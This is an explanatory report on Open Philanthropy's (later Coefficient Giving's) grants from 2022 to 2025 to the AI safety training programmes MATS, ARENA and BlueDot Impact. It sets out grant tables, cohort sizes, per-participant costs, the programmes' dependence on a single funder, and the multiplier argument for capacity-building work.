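# Open Philanthropy's funding of MATS, ARENA and BlueDot Impact, 2022 to 2025

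## What are these training programmes, and why did Open Philanthropy fund them?

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation. Between 2022 and 2025 it became the main funder of programmes that prepare people to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. These programmes included BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety and governance; ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches machine learning engineering; and MATS, long known as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which pairs new researchers with experienced ones. Its support for MATS grew from about $1 million for one cohort to $23.6 million over two years.

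### The funder and its records

Most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that the couple chose to set up a separate project with the charity evaluator GiveWell instead of hiring their own foundation staff. That project became Open Philanthropy, which became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, by which time it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by its communications director, describes its role for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Other donors came in late, and Alexander Berger, the chief executive, put their share of the funds it raised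 or directed in 2024 at about 15% (*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, 2025).

Open Philanthropy's grant records use the word "recommended" because other bodies held the money. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lists the bodies that pay: the Good Ventures Foundation, an affiliated action fund, and donor-advised funds at two outside charities. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, where the donor suggests grants and the charity formally makes them.) The paying body runs its own legal checks, so a recommendation does not guarantee a grant. In practice, though, Open Philanthropy decided which grants were made, since over 99% of those it recommended have gone through.

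Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* is a typical entry in its grants database. It lists a focus area, the recipient (AI Safety Support), the amount ($2,381,609) and the award month (May 2024). Two short paragraphs then describe MATS and refer to the previous grant.

The recipient is the organisation that received the money, which may be a fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that receives and manages funds for a project that is not a legal entity. The amount here combines two grants without showing the size of each. The award month is not the date of payment or the start of the period in which the recipient may spend the money. The award documents give the start and end dates. When a restricted grant ends, Coefficient Giving requires the recipient to return unspent money or ask for more time. This condition does not apply to general support, which a recipient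 may spend as it sees fit.

Open Philanthropy published even less about its reasons. *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes a procedure in which communications staff drafted an account of each grant and why the organisation made it, the staff member who had investigated the grant approved the text, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. The May 2024 entry barely explains why Open Philanthropy made the grant. It doesn't compare the grant with other uses of the money or state what would count as success. Open Philanthropy probably has something of this sort internally, because Berger wrote that grantmaking staff record predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve.

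The focus areas recorded for the grants are also inconsistent. Open Philanthropy filed its November 2022 grant for MATS under potential risks from advanced AI, but filed the June 2023 grants under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. A $3,382,029 award of June 2024 is listed under AI risk in one copy of the entry (Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*) and under capacity building in the matching Good Ventures record, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. Adding up the grants by focus area could therefore give different totals from different copies.

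Open Philanthropy published almost all its grants but withheld some for safety, privacy or effectiveness reasons, and Berger noted that the database generally left out funding from donors other than Good Ventures. The database total for a programme is therefore the minimum that Open Philanthropy directed to it. Since it was renamed Coefficient Giving, the organisation has had a separate list for each of its funds. According to its page *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, most grants got a written summary until mid-2025.

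### What participants do

BlueDot's programme requires the least commitment of the three. Its courses are free and fully online, and the shortest is a two-hour introduction that anyone can work through alone. In the main courses, as BlueDot Impact now describes them, participants read for two to three hours a week and then join a two-hour live discussion with about eight others, led by someone who knows the subject. A 25-hour course on the strategic landscape of AI takes five weeks part-time or five days full-time. There are courses of similar length on AI governance and on technical safety, and one on biosecurity. The technical course assumes only a basic understanding of how language models are trained. Participants mostly learn and debate the field's ideas, except in a 30-hour "project sprint" for people who can already code, where each participant produces a small piece of safety research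 or engineering with weekly advice from a mentor.

ARENA is for people who want technical AI safety jobs and need the engineering skills to do them. Participants practise writing code to build and train models, which is the machine learning work behind the kind of paper on model behaviour that a BlueDot group might discuss.

MATS is the most like a job of the three programmes. Its fellows (formerly called scholars) do research under a mentor who already works in the field, often at an AI company or a safety research group. For summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager for each fellow. About 75% of fellows go on to a further six to twelve months of funded research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that MATS admits 4–7% of applicants and runs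 more than one cohort a year, with around 100 people in each.

Some people move through these programmes in roughly the order of ideas, engineering and research, but none is a required step towards the next. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, took the first run of AI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course from which BlueDot grew, and then joined the MATS pilot. Marius Hobbhahn came to MATS in early 2023 from a machine learning PhD and a personal research grant, and went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Adam Kaufman joined a student reading group at Harvard, met the head of the research group Redwood Research at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. Neel Nanda, who does safety research at Google DeepMind, lists none of the three programmes among the main influences on his career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*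 (Bergal, 2026) gives these histories, which Bergal picked by hand, so they cannot show how common each route is.

### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds these programmes. The team calls its work capacity building, which means increasing the number and skill of people working on a problem. The fullest public argument for it is in her March 2026 post, and it centres on what she calls the multiplier effect. Suppose you can spend a little time either on direct work, such as safety research, or on getting an equally talented friend to take up direct work for life. The second option looks far better, because you lose a small part of your own career and add a whole one, which almost doubles your lifetime impact.

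Suppose your own career of direct work is worth *V*, and recruiting a friend uses up a fraction *c* of it. Recruiting raises the probability that your friend enters the field by *p*, and their career there is worth *q* times yours. You give up *cV* of direct work for an expected gain of *pqV*, so recruiting is worthwhile whenever *pq* is greater than *c*. In the example, *q* is 1, *p* is close to 1 and *c* is tiny, but recruiting can be worthwhile with a much smaller *p*. If it took 5% of your career and your friend were equally able, *p* would only need to be above 5%. Since *p* counts only the increase due to recruiting, a friend who would have joined anyway adds nothing.

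Bergal says the argument depends on two premises. The first is about how good the direct work you gave up would have been, and the second is that persuading people of similar talent is tractable, which is far from obvious when so many careers depend on chance. Most of her post defends the second premise, using the career histories and a 2023 survey in which 60% of respondents named something her team funded among their top four influences. She offers less support for the first, saying she has no rigorous method for comparing direct work with capacity building. Her intuition is that many of the people whom larger safety organisations are now hiring could found or help lead capacity-building organisations, and would do more good that way.

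The example is about how one person spends time, whereas Open Philanthropy was spending money. A grantmaker has to ask how much it costs to bring in one more capable person, and what the same money would have bought elsewhere. Bergal does not estimate either. She does give a reason to favour programmes over content such as books and videos. A few pieces of content reach enormous audiences and most reach almost nobody, but in her experience a programme or event can do a good deal without being exceptional. She guesses that being in a room with others at the same stage makes a career change feel realistic.

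Bergal gives her personal view, though she thinks a number of colleagues share it. Her post argues for her own line of work and appeals to people to join it, rather than explaining why any particular grant was made. Her team is one of three major teams working on AI risk at Coefficient Giving. It has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away over $150 million in 2025, which covered conferences, university groups and career advice as well as training. When she joined in 2021, she split her time between capacity building and technical safety grants. She later moved fully to capacity building because she judged that team several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking are significantly better than they were then.

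### What the funder said at the time

A post from 2026 is weak evidence of the team's thinking in 2022. The team also published a fair amount in the years between, and its emphasis changed over that time.

In July 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for "outreach" projects. The aim was to draw people towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority. It mainly had in mind programmes for people aged 15 to 25. AI safety was one of several themes, and the hypothetical examples included a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science undergraduates.

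By early 2022, Open Philanthropy's stated problem was a shortage of people. A hiring notice described a "funding overhang", in which there was money for much more work than was happening and important projects struggled to find suitable staff. That March, Claire Zabel, who led the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team, explained how the team would respond (Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*). Its commitments had grown from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021. In most cases it would now put "time-effectiveness" ahead of cost-effectiveness, and spend more money if that saved the labour of people committed to the cause. It would also spend less time evaluating proposals, since she expected most of what it wanted to fund to meet its standard for funding.

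This argument resembles the multiplier argument, but it also depends on the belief that money was plentiful. MATS fits it only in part. Stipends and housing turn money into research time, as Zabel wanted, but mentoring takes up the time of experienced researchers, who were in short supply. Recruitment aimed specifically at AI safety was still mostly a prospect. Zabel listed it among the things on which she could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more, and gave the example of AGI Safety Fundamentals, then a project of a Cambridge effective altruism group.

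The team later changed its name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". In 2024 it replaced the outreach call with two new ones, and Eli Rose and Asya Bergal wrote the one on AI. In that call, Open Philanthropy defined capacity building as helping new people into work on the risks of transformative AI, supporting those already in it, and contributing to public discussion. "Transformative" meant change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Training and mentorship came first in the list of things it would fund, and its examples of past grants included BlueDot's courses and MATS but not ARENA. The call excluded most direct research, though Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the line can be unclear, as it is for a programme whose fellows write papers. The team had already funded several programmes in technical alignment,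 and thought information security and the governance of computing power might be relatively neglected.

In his report on 2024, Berger wrote more about the programmes' results than about the reasons for funding them, and he did not set out the multiplier argument. He reported that MATS was training more than 100 aspiring researchers a year, that a recent graduate had won a best paper award at a leading AI conference, and that BlueDot had been shortlisted for two British education awards.

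In his 2026 letter, Berger writes that Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 in 2019 to what would become MATS, then a side project of some students linked to Stanford. He recalls that such early funding "felt highly speculative at the time". (He also discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.) By early 2025, Berger writes, the main bottlenecks in technical AI safety were talent and funding. The shortage of people that Zabel had described remained, and money had become a constraint too.

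## How much did Open Philanthropy give MATS, and how did the grants change?

Open Philanthropy's listed grants to MATS for 2022 to 2025 total about $43.4 million, more than half of it from a single grant in May 2025. The table below gives every listed grant, beginning with the first to a programme called MATS, so it leaves out the $250,000 that Berger dates to 2019. Until mid-2024 the money went to organisations that worked with MATS: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), AI Safety Support (AISS) and Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. A charity called MATS Research now runs the programme.

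| Award month | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | BERI | $195,000 | First cohort |
| Apr 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| Oct 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension |
| Nov 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort |
| Nov 2022 | AISS | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |
| Apr 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension of third cohort |
| June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | Fourth cohort |
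| June 2023 | AISS | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort |
| Nov 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS programme, no cohort named |
| Nov 2023 | AISS | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort |
| May 2024 | AISS | $2,381,609 | MATS 6.0 and 7.0 |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | MATS 6.0 and 7.0 |
| Oct 2024 | AISS | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and scholars |
| Dec 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 cohort |
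| 2025, month unknown | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 cohort |
| May 2025 | MATS Research | $23,648,000 | General support over two years |

Some rows combine several grants. According to Open Philanthropy, the $195,000 for the first cohort and the $1,008,127 for the second were each made up of three grants. Open Philanthropy changed the second figure in January 2023 and did not give the earlier one.

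The evidence for the two 2025 rows is weaker than for the rest. The $23,648,000 grant is listed on a third-party site that collects grant data. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures appears to have a public page for it, but a payment in MATS's own accounts supports the figure. The $2,321,550 comes from a one-sentence summary beneath the June 2024 entry in Open Philanthropy's grants database, which describes a pair of grants for research projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* gives the same purpose for the $660,000 grant of December 2024. The table counts that grant separately from the pair because the summary has "2025" in its title. If the pair includes the December grant, the total is $660,000 too high.

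### Growth by year and by cohort

By calendar year, the grants total $5.1 million in 2022, $5.3 million in 2023, $7.1 million in 2024 and $26.0 million in 2025. The 2025 total is more than three and a half times the 2024 total, mostly because the May 2025 grant covers two years. Spread evenly, that grant comes to $11.8 million a year. Adding the research expenses gives $14.1 million for 2025, about twice the 2024 total.

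Calendar years also cut across cohorts, since Open Philanthropy tended to award money in November for a winter cohort. Grouping the grants by cohort shows less steady growth:

- The second cohort, in summer 2022, received about $1.5 million if the first London grant belongs to it.
- The third received $3.8 million, including its London extension.
- The fourth received only $1.7 million, from the separate grants that Open Philanthropy made to BERI and AISS.
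- The fifth received $3.4 million.
- The sixth and seventh together received $8.7 million, including research expenses but not the $709,567 extension.

Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the dip in summer 2023. Other donors may have paid more that season, or MATS may have had money left over from the winter.

The two-year grant is hard to compare with the others per cohort. MATS ran two cohorts a year in 2025 and began moving to three in 2026, so the grant probably covers four or five, at $4.7 million to $5.9 million each. That is three to four times what the summer 2022 cohort received.

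### From a Stanford project to an independent charity

Open Philanthropy named MATS, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and BERI in its first grants. MATS was part of SERI, a Stanford University group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, and was called SERI MATS for its first two years. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy described it as a two-month programme in which students would research problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) under a mentor. The money went to BERI, MATS's fiscal sponsor until 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*.

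AISS came in with the third cohort. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,538,000 in November 2022 to collaborate with SERI on the programme, alongside the larger sum that Open Philanthropy gave BERI in the same month. What each of them paid for is not clear from these records. BERI received 57% of the two organisations' combined funding for the third cohort, 26% for the fourth and 78% for the fifth, so there was no fixed split. (AISS and Conjecture also received grants for ARENA, so the recipient's name alone doesn't identify a MATS grant.)

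SERI last appears in the June 2023 grants. That November, Open Philanthropy called the programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and described it as a collaboration between BERI and AISS. Earlier descriptions of the programme's subjects mention only alignment, while this one adds governance and interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

MATS became financially independent over the following year. MATS Research has published a 990-N for 2023, the brief notice that very small US charities file with the IRS, so it already existed that year but handled little money. The first payment it lists is $1,000 from BERI on 29 January 2024, presumably a test transfer, since another $499,000 followed four days later. BERI sent two more payments of $500,000 each by early June, for a total of $1.5 million.

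Over the same months, Open Philanthropy moved its MATS funding from AISS to MATS Research. For MATS 6.0 and 7.0, it gave AISS $2.4 million in May 2024 and MATS Research $3.4 million in June. AISS received one more grant that October, to let up to ten mentors and scholars continue their research (Good Ventures, *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*). Every later grant in the table went directly to MATS Research.

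### From single cohorts to general support

For its first few years, MATS had funding for little more than one cohort at a time, and Open Philanthropy often awarded the money shortly before a cohort began. It awarded the grants for the fourth cohort, in summer 2023, that June. MATS may have had informal assurances earlier, but the timing looks tight for a programme that has to choose fellows and book housing well in advance. For summer 2025, applications closed on 18 April and the programme began on 16 June (MATS, 2025).

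The 2024 grants covered two cohorts at once, which gave MATS more notice of its funding for the second. Open Philanthropy also paid for particular costs, including research expenses. The two research-expenses entries for winter 2024–25 total about $3.0 million. That is roughly as much as the cohort's share of the main 2024 grants, which is about $2.9 million if split evenly between MATS 6.0 and 7.0.

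The May 2025 grant replaced much of this with two years of general support. MATS could now move money between cohorts, or spend it on staff and offices, without asking Open Philanthropy to approve each change.

The following year MATS added a third annual intake. Its first autumn cohort was scheduled for 28 September to 4 December 2026, with new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations or building up the field. General support would have made this expansion easier to plan, but Open Philanthropy might well have paid for a third intake under the old arrangement too, so the change in grant type is at most part of the explanation.

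### From Berkeley to London

The summer 2022 cohort spent five weeks online and then eight weeks in person in Berkeley, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. In October 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* recorded $457,380 for a London extension of a cohort that had started in Berkeley, with Conjecture providing office space and operations support. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* recorded another $245,000 for the same purpose for the third cohort.

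Those two grants, totalling $702,380, are the only ones in the table specifically for London. MATS stayed there, and by 2025 London was also a site for the main programme. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, most fellows still took part from Berkeley, and those who chose London usually wanted to be near their mentor or preferred to work in the UK. MATS now has a British subsidiary, MATS Research UK Ltd, which the American charity controls as its only member.

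The grants don't show how much the London site costs, because once Open Philanthropy was paying MATS Research directly, any London spending came out of the same money as Berkeley spending.

### The size of the cohorts

The summer 2022 cohort, which MATS calls its first full-scale programme, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. The last two cohorts before March 2025 each had about 80 to 90 fellows. MATS counted 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025. In *Summer 2026*, MATS announced a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest so far. When it advertised that cohort, MATS said it had had 446 fellows over the previous four years.

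Between summer 2022 and summer 2025, the number of fellows roughly tripled. Listed funding per cohort grew three- to fourfold over about the same period, based on the rough division of the two-year grant above. Based on the listed grants alone, most of that increase seems to reflect larger cohorts.

The number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows. There were more than four fellows for every mentor in summer 2022, fewer than two in summer 2025, and little more than one in the plan for summer 2026. MATS expanded by finding many more mentors, not by giving each one more people to supervise. This matters for the shortage of experienced researchers that Zabel described in 2022, because each mentor presumably gives up some research time, although several mentors can share a fellow and the hours may vary a lot.

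### What MATS received

MATS publishes the cash it has received since it became independent, with dates and payers, which makes it possible to check some of the grants from the other side. (It uses the name Coefficient Giving throughout, including for payments made before the funder took that name.)

The 2024 records match to the dollar. Open Philanthropy's June 2024 entry of $3,382,029 combines two grants, which MATS received as $3,000,000 on 11 June and $382,029 on 15 November. MATS received the $660,000 for research expenses on 30 December. All three payments came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that hosts donor-advised funds.

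These payments come to $4.0 million, or 65% of the $6.2 million in cash that MATS lists for 2024. That percentage is too low as a measure of dependence on Open Philanthropy, because MATS's list covers only payments to MATS Research and omits the $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy granted to AISS that year. Adding the AISS grants raises Open Philanthropy's share to 76%. The $1.5 million from BERI may also have come from Open Philanthropy. BERI had received $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy for MATS in November 2023 and could have passed on what remained when its sponsorship ended, but MATS does not state the source of BERI's payments. If they were Open Philanthropy's money, its share would be 92%.

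*MATS RESEARCH INC*, a profile on the charity data site Impala, lists a 2024 operating budget of around $2.9 million, less than half the cash MATS received. MATS may have carried a good deal of that cash into 2025, and AISS was probably still paying some of the programme's costs.

The most important match for 2025 is with the two-year grant of $23,648,000. On 23 July, MATS received $11,823,980, which is $20 less than half the grant, through National Philanthropic Trust, another host of donor-advised funds. The missing $20 looks like a bank charge. The payment is strong evidence that the grant is real and that the funder planned to pay it in two equal parts.

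Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving supplied another $8.2 million that year, which is harder to trace. It came in three payments: $1,520,150 and $3,038,300 from Good Ventures on 6 and 7 May, and $3,629,280 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation on 12 September. The $2,321,550 for research expenses should be part of this total, although no payment or combination of payments equals it. Subtracting it leaves about $5.9 million that doesn't correspond to any listed grant.

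No further 2025 grant to MATS has turned up in the public records. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists the ten latest awards in that area, from March to June 2025. One went to BlueDot and none to MATS, so even the two-year grant is missing. Payment through a donor-advised fund can't fully explain this, because Good Ventures listed the June 2024 grants, which MATS received through such a fund. An award made in January or February would be too early for the list. Other donors may have supplied part of the money, Open Philanthropy may have chosen not to publish a grant, or the September payment may have been an early instalment of the second half of the two-year grant.

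If the $5.9 million was additional money, Open Philanthropy committed about $31.8 million to MATS in 2025 and about $49.3 million in total from 2022 to 2025. Funding would then have grown much faster than the number of fellows.

### Dependence on one funder

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving supplied $20.0 million of the $20.9 million in cash MATS received in 2025, or 96%. The largest other payment was $450,000 from BERI, again of unstated origin. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI safety work, gave $289,000, and the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $68,294. In total, donors other than Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving provided about $880,000, which is less than a tenth of one year's share of the two-year grant and too little to run anything like MATS's present programme.

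The accounts list AI companies only as donors of computing credits and access to their products. MATS estimates that Anthropic's 2024 gift was worth $35,000, Google's 2025 gift $100,000 and OpenAI's March 2026 gift $120,000. Thinking Machines also gave research grants, but MATS does not estimate their value. These sums exclude the time of employees who act as mentors, which may be the companies' larger contribution.

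MATS lists no cash donations for 2026, and no new grant from Coefficient Giving for that year has turned up. If Coefficient Giving paid the second half of the two-year grant a year after the first, MATS would have received another $11.8 million around July 2026. The grant should last until about mid-2027, and Coefficient Giving has not publicly committed to funding MATS after that.

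## How much went to ARENA and BlueDot Impact?

In June 2025, a month after the two-year grant to MATS, Good Ventures listed a three-year grant of $25,649,888 to BlueDot Impact. That brought BlueDot's listed grants since 2022 to about $32.1 million, compared with about $1.8 million for ARENA.

### The grants to ARENA

| Award month | Recipient | Amount | Earlier figure | Course it probably paid for |
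|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Not stated | $18,800 | | ARENA 1.0 |
| May 2023 | AI Safety Support | $146,165 | | ARENA 2.0 |
| Mid-2023 | Conjecture | $223,569 | | ARENA 2.0 |
| Nov 2023 | Not stated | $98,186 (£80,268) | $127,350 (£100,000) | ARENA 3.0 |
| July 2024 | ARENA | $318,272 (£245,895) | Unknown | ARENA 4.0 |
| Jan 2025 | ARENA | $1,037,061 (£845,790) | $1,000,000 (£817,200) | ARENA 5.0 to 7.0 |

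These grants add up to $1,842,053. The last column is mostly a guess based on the dates. The guess is strongest for the January 2025 grant, because ARENA counted the course it ran in early 2026 as part of its "2025 grant period" and compared it with the two before.

After a first grant of $18,800, Open Philanthropy made two larger grants for ARENA's second course. One went to Conjecture as host. The other, listed in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023), went to the charity that was also handling money for MATS. In ARENA's account of the course, O'Rourke and McDougall write that participants worked in MATS's London office, which is consistent with Conjecture being the host.

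Two ARENA grants made between February and November 2023 are easy to miss. Open Philanthropy usually mentions the previous grant when it describes a new one, but it described the November grant as following the one from February. A reader who used these references to trace ARENA's funding backwards from 2025 would miss $369,734, a fifth of the total.

Open Philanthropy also changed three of the six amounts after publishing them. It cut the November 2023 grant by about a fifth. It changed the July 2024 grant within about a month, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024), which gives only the new figure. The January 2025 grant was £817,200 in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) and rose by 3.5% in May 2025. The two changes with known figures almost cancel out, so ARENA's total is about the same with the original or revised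 amounts.

### ARENA's courses

| Course | Dates | Length | Applications | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 2.0 | May–June 2023 | 6 weeks | Unknown | About 16 |
| ARENA 3.0 | Early 2024 | 4 weeks | Unknown | 11 |
| ARENA 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | 5 weeks | Unknown | 33 |
| ARENA 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | 5 weeks | About 350 | 28 |
| ARENA 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 5 weeks | About 280 | 27 |
| ARENA 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | 5 weeks | About 370 | 29 |
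| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 5 weeks | 571 | 26 |

The figure of 16 for ARENA 2.0 is the number of people who answered its exit survey, so the true number may be a little higher.

The course now usually starts with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on how language models work internally, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its outputs) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). In the last week they do a small project of their own and hear talks about careers. Most of the work is coding exercises, which participants do in pairs with teaching assistants on hand. ARENA added the evaluations week in 2024, when it also tripled its intake.

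Since then the course has hardly grown, but it now runs more often. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth course, up from about 370 for the seventh, and started with 27 people, one of whom left partway through. It wants to expand "in the near future" and has scheduled a ninth course for October and November 2026.

All the recent courses took place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety organisations and training programmes. ARENA moved there partly to save money. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that ARENA 2.0 was "quite expensive to run" and that the programme could keep most of its value on a much tighter budget. They expected desks at LISA to cost less.

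The grants fit that account. If the last column of the grants table is right, Open Philanthropy paid about $23,000 per participant for ARENA 2.0. The amount fell to about $8,900 for ARENA 3.0, which was two weeks shorter, then rose to about $9,600 for ARENA 4.0 and about $12,300 under the January 2025 grant, which covered 84 people across three courses.

Housing explains some of the increase. After complaints about accommodation at ARENA 4.0, ARENA raised its housing budget and had someone visit each property before the next course. It later moved everyone from scattered Airbnbs to a single block near the office, at a slightly higher cost. For the eighth course it used a building in Canary Wharf, 40 minutes from LISA and without air conditioning, and participants complained about the commute and the summer heat.

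These averages are only a rough guide to what a place costs. They leave out money from any other donors, and they divide the whole of each grant among the in-person participants, although ARENA also publishes its teaching materials for anyone to use. By the end of 2023, its Slack group for people studying online had more than 300 members. After ARENA 6.0, ARENA decided that helping independent learners and outside programmes would be a better use of its resources than small improvements to the London course. It has since built a new website for the materials and added a chapter on alignment science, and it hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026.

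The averages may also miss some of the office's cost. Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI*, a page on a site that collects grant data, lists a separate 2025 Open Philanthropy grant to LISA of £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) for general support. That is more than ARENA received that year. If LISA charges ARENA less than the space costs, Open Philanthropy is paying for part of ARENA through LISA.

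### The grants to BlueDot Impact

| Award month | Amount | Earlier figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | | Not stated |
| June 2023 | $388,890 (£300,000) | | Not stated |
| July 2023 | $1,542,364 (£1,220,321) | | Not stated |
| Aug 2024 | $2,468,511 | $4,977,548 (£3,867,018) | Two years |
| June 2025 | $25,649,888 | | Three years |

The five grants total $32,058,653, or about $30.0 million without the June 2022 grant. All were for general support and went to BlueDot itself. Good Ventures described the first as part of Open Philanthropy's work on "growing and empowering the EA [effective altruism] community". That grant came in the year BlueDot was founded, a few months after Zabel described AGI Safety Fundamentals as a Cambridge group's project.

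Open Philanthropy first listed its August 2024 grant to BlueDot Impact at about $4,977,548. In February 2025 it lowered the amount to $2,468,511, the figure in Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2024). The description still gives a period of two years. Open Philanthropy published no reason for the reduction.

BlueDot's grants totaled $8.9 million at the end of 2024, but a few months later the total for the same grants had been revised to $6.4 million. The choice of figure affects how large the 2025 increase looks. Over the three years from June 2022, the earlier grants average $2.1 million a year on the revised figure and $3.0 million on the original. The 2025 grant, at about $8.5 million a year, is four times the revised average but less than three times the original one.

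The choice of figure also affects how dependent BlueDot appears to be on Open Philanthropy. BlueDot Impact says it has raised $35 million since 2022. The listed grants make up about 92% of that using the revised figure, and 99% using the original. The difference between these percentages isn't very informative, because $35 million is a round number and BlueDot may count grants differently from the funder. Either way, BlueDot has raised very little from anyone else.

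### BlueDot's courses

BlueDot says it has trained more than 5,000 professionals since 2022, including technical staff at AI companies and government policymakers. It doesn't say whether that figure includes people who took only its two-hour introduction. It is based in London and has an office in San Francisco. Besides teaching, it runs a directory of former participants, a Slack workspace and networking events, and issues certificates that people can show to employers.

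Open Philanthropy's description of BlueDot became more specific over time. In Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2023), and again in 2024, it described online courses that help people "increase the impact of their careers". For the 2025 grant, it described BlueDot's mission as building the workforce needed to "safely navigate transformative AI", which is close to BlueDot's own wording. The change probably reflects a real shift of emphasis towards AI, though BlueDot still teaches a biosecurity course, part of which covers attacks using AI.

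### Why BlueDot receives so much more

Under the 2025 grants, BlueDot receives about $8.5 million a year and ARENA about $1.0 million, probably because BlueDot teaches far more people. BlueDot has taught 5,000 people in total, or somewhat more than 1,000 a year, while ARENA taught 84 under its whole 2025 grant.

But the number of people trained doesn't fully explain the gap, because a place on a BlueDot course should cost much less than one at ARENA. BlueDot's main courses take 25 to 30 hours online, while ARENA provides about 200 hours of full-time teaching in London, with housing and meals. BlueDot has trained roughly 1,250 people a year on average, if the total covers four years. At that rate, the new grant would come to about $6,800 per person, more than half of what Open Philanthropy pays per ARENA participant, for about an eighth of the hours.

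Open Philanthropy was probably paying for BlueDot to grow, to do things other than run courses, or both, since it seems unlikely that it meant to pay that much for the same courses at the same scale. The published description doesn't include a budget or a target for the number of people trained, so it doesn't show how much of the money was for each.

BlueDot is also easier to expand, because it can add another online group whenever it finds someone to lead the discussion. ARENA needs desks, bedrooms and teaching assistants in the same city for five weeks, and at its eighth course several participants already found LISA too noisy and crowded to concentrate in. ARENA's pool of suitable applicants is also limited, because it selects people with a coding test and interviews and looks for those who already know something about AI safety. Still, with 571 applications for about 30 places, it could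 probably have filled more places with more money and space.

BlueDot can also plan further ahead than ARENA. It has general support until about mid-2028, while ARENA's January 2025 grant was for the programme itself and paid for courses that began over the following 12 months. ARENA thanked Coefficient Giving for its support again after the eighth course, in mid-2026, so the funding seems to have continued, but no new grant has appeared in the public records.

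### Grants to similar programmes

Open Philanthropy also funded other programmes of this kind. ERA, which runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, received $2,344,072, more than all of ARENA's grants together. Open Philanthropy had funded such work in Cambridge since March 2022, when it gave $509,543 for a summer research programme for students, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*. It later gave about $1,014,116 for a Cambridge student fellowship that had previously run under another name and was probably the same programme. It also funded Pivotal, another research fellowship, and gave $617,000 for the Astra Fellowship, which places people with experienced AI safety researchers in Berkeley. The smaller grants included $140,382 for ML4Good, which runs free eight-day residential bootcamps, and $77,000 to AI Safety Argentina for six-month scholarships at the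 University of Buenos Aires. Some of these programmes had links to ARENA. ML4Good asked to use ARENA's teaching materials in 2023, and several people from ARENA 2.0 went straight on to ERA's fellowship.

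## What did the money achieve, and how good is the evidence?

Most MATS alumni now seem to work on AI safety. It is much less clear how many of them would be doing so without MATS, and there is even less evidence on BlueDot Impact's courses.

### Where MATS fellows went

The newest figures come from recruitment material. In its call for autumn 2026 applicants, MATS said that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working directly on AI safety or security and 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups. It didn't explain how it counted them. When raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, Kidd gave the same 10% for alumni who had founded "AI safety orgs or teams", a broader category, so at least the 10% figure is imprecise.

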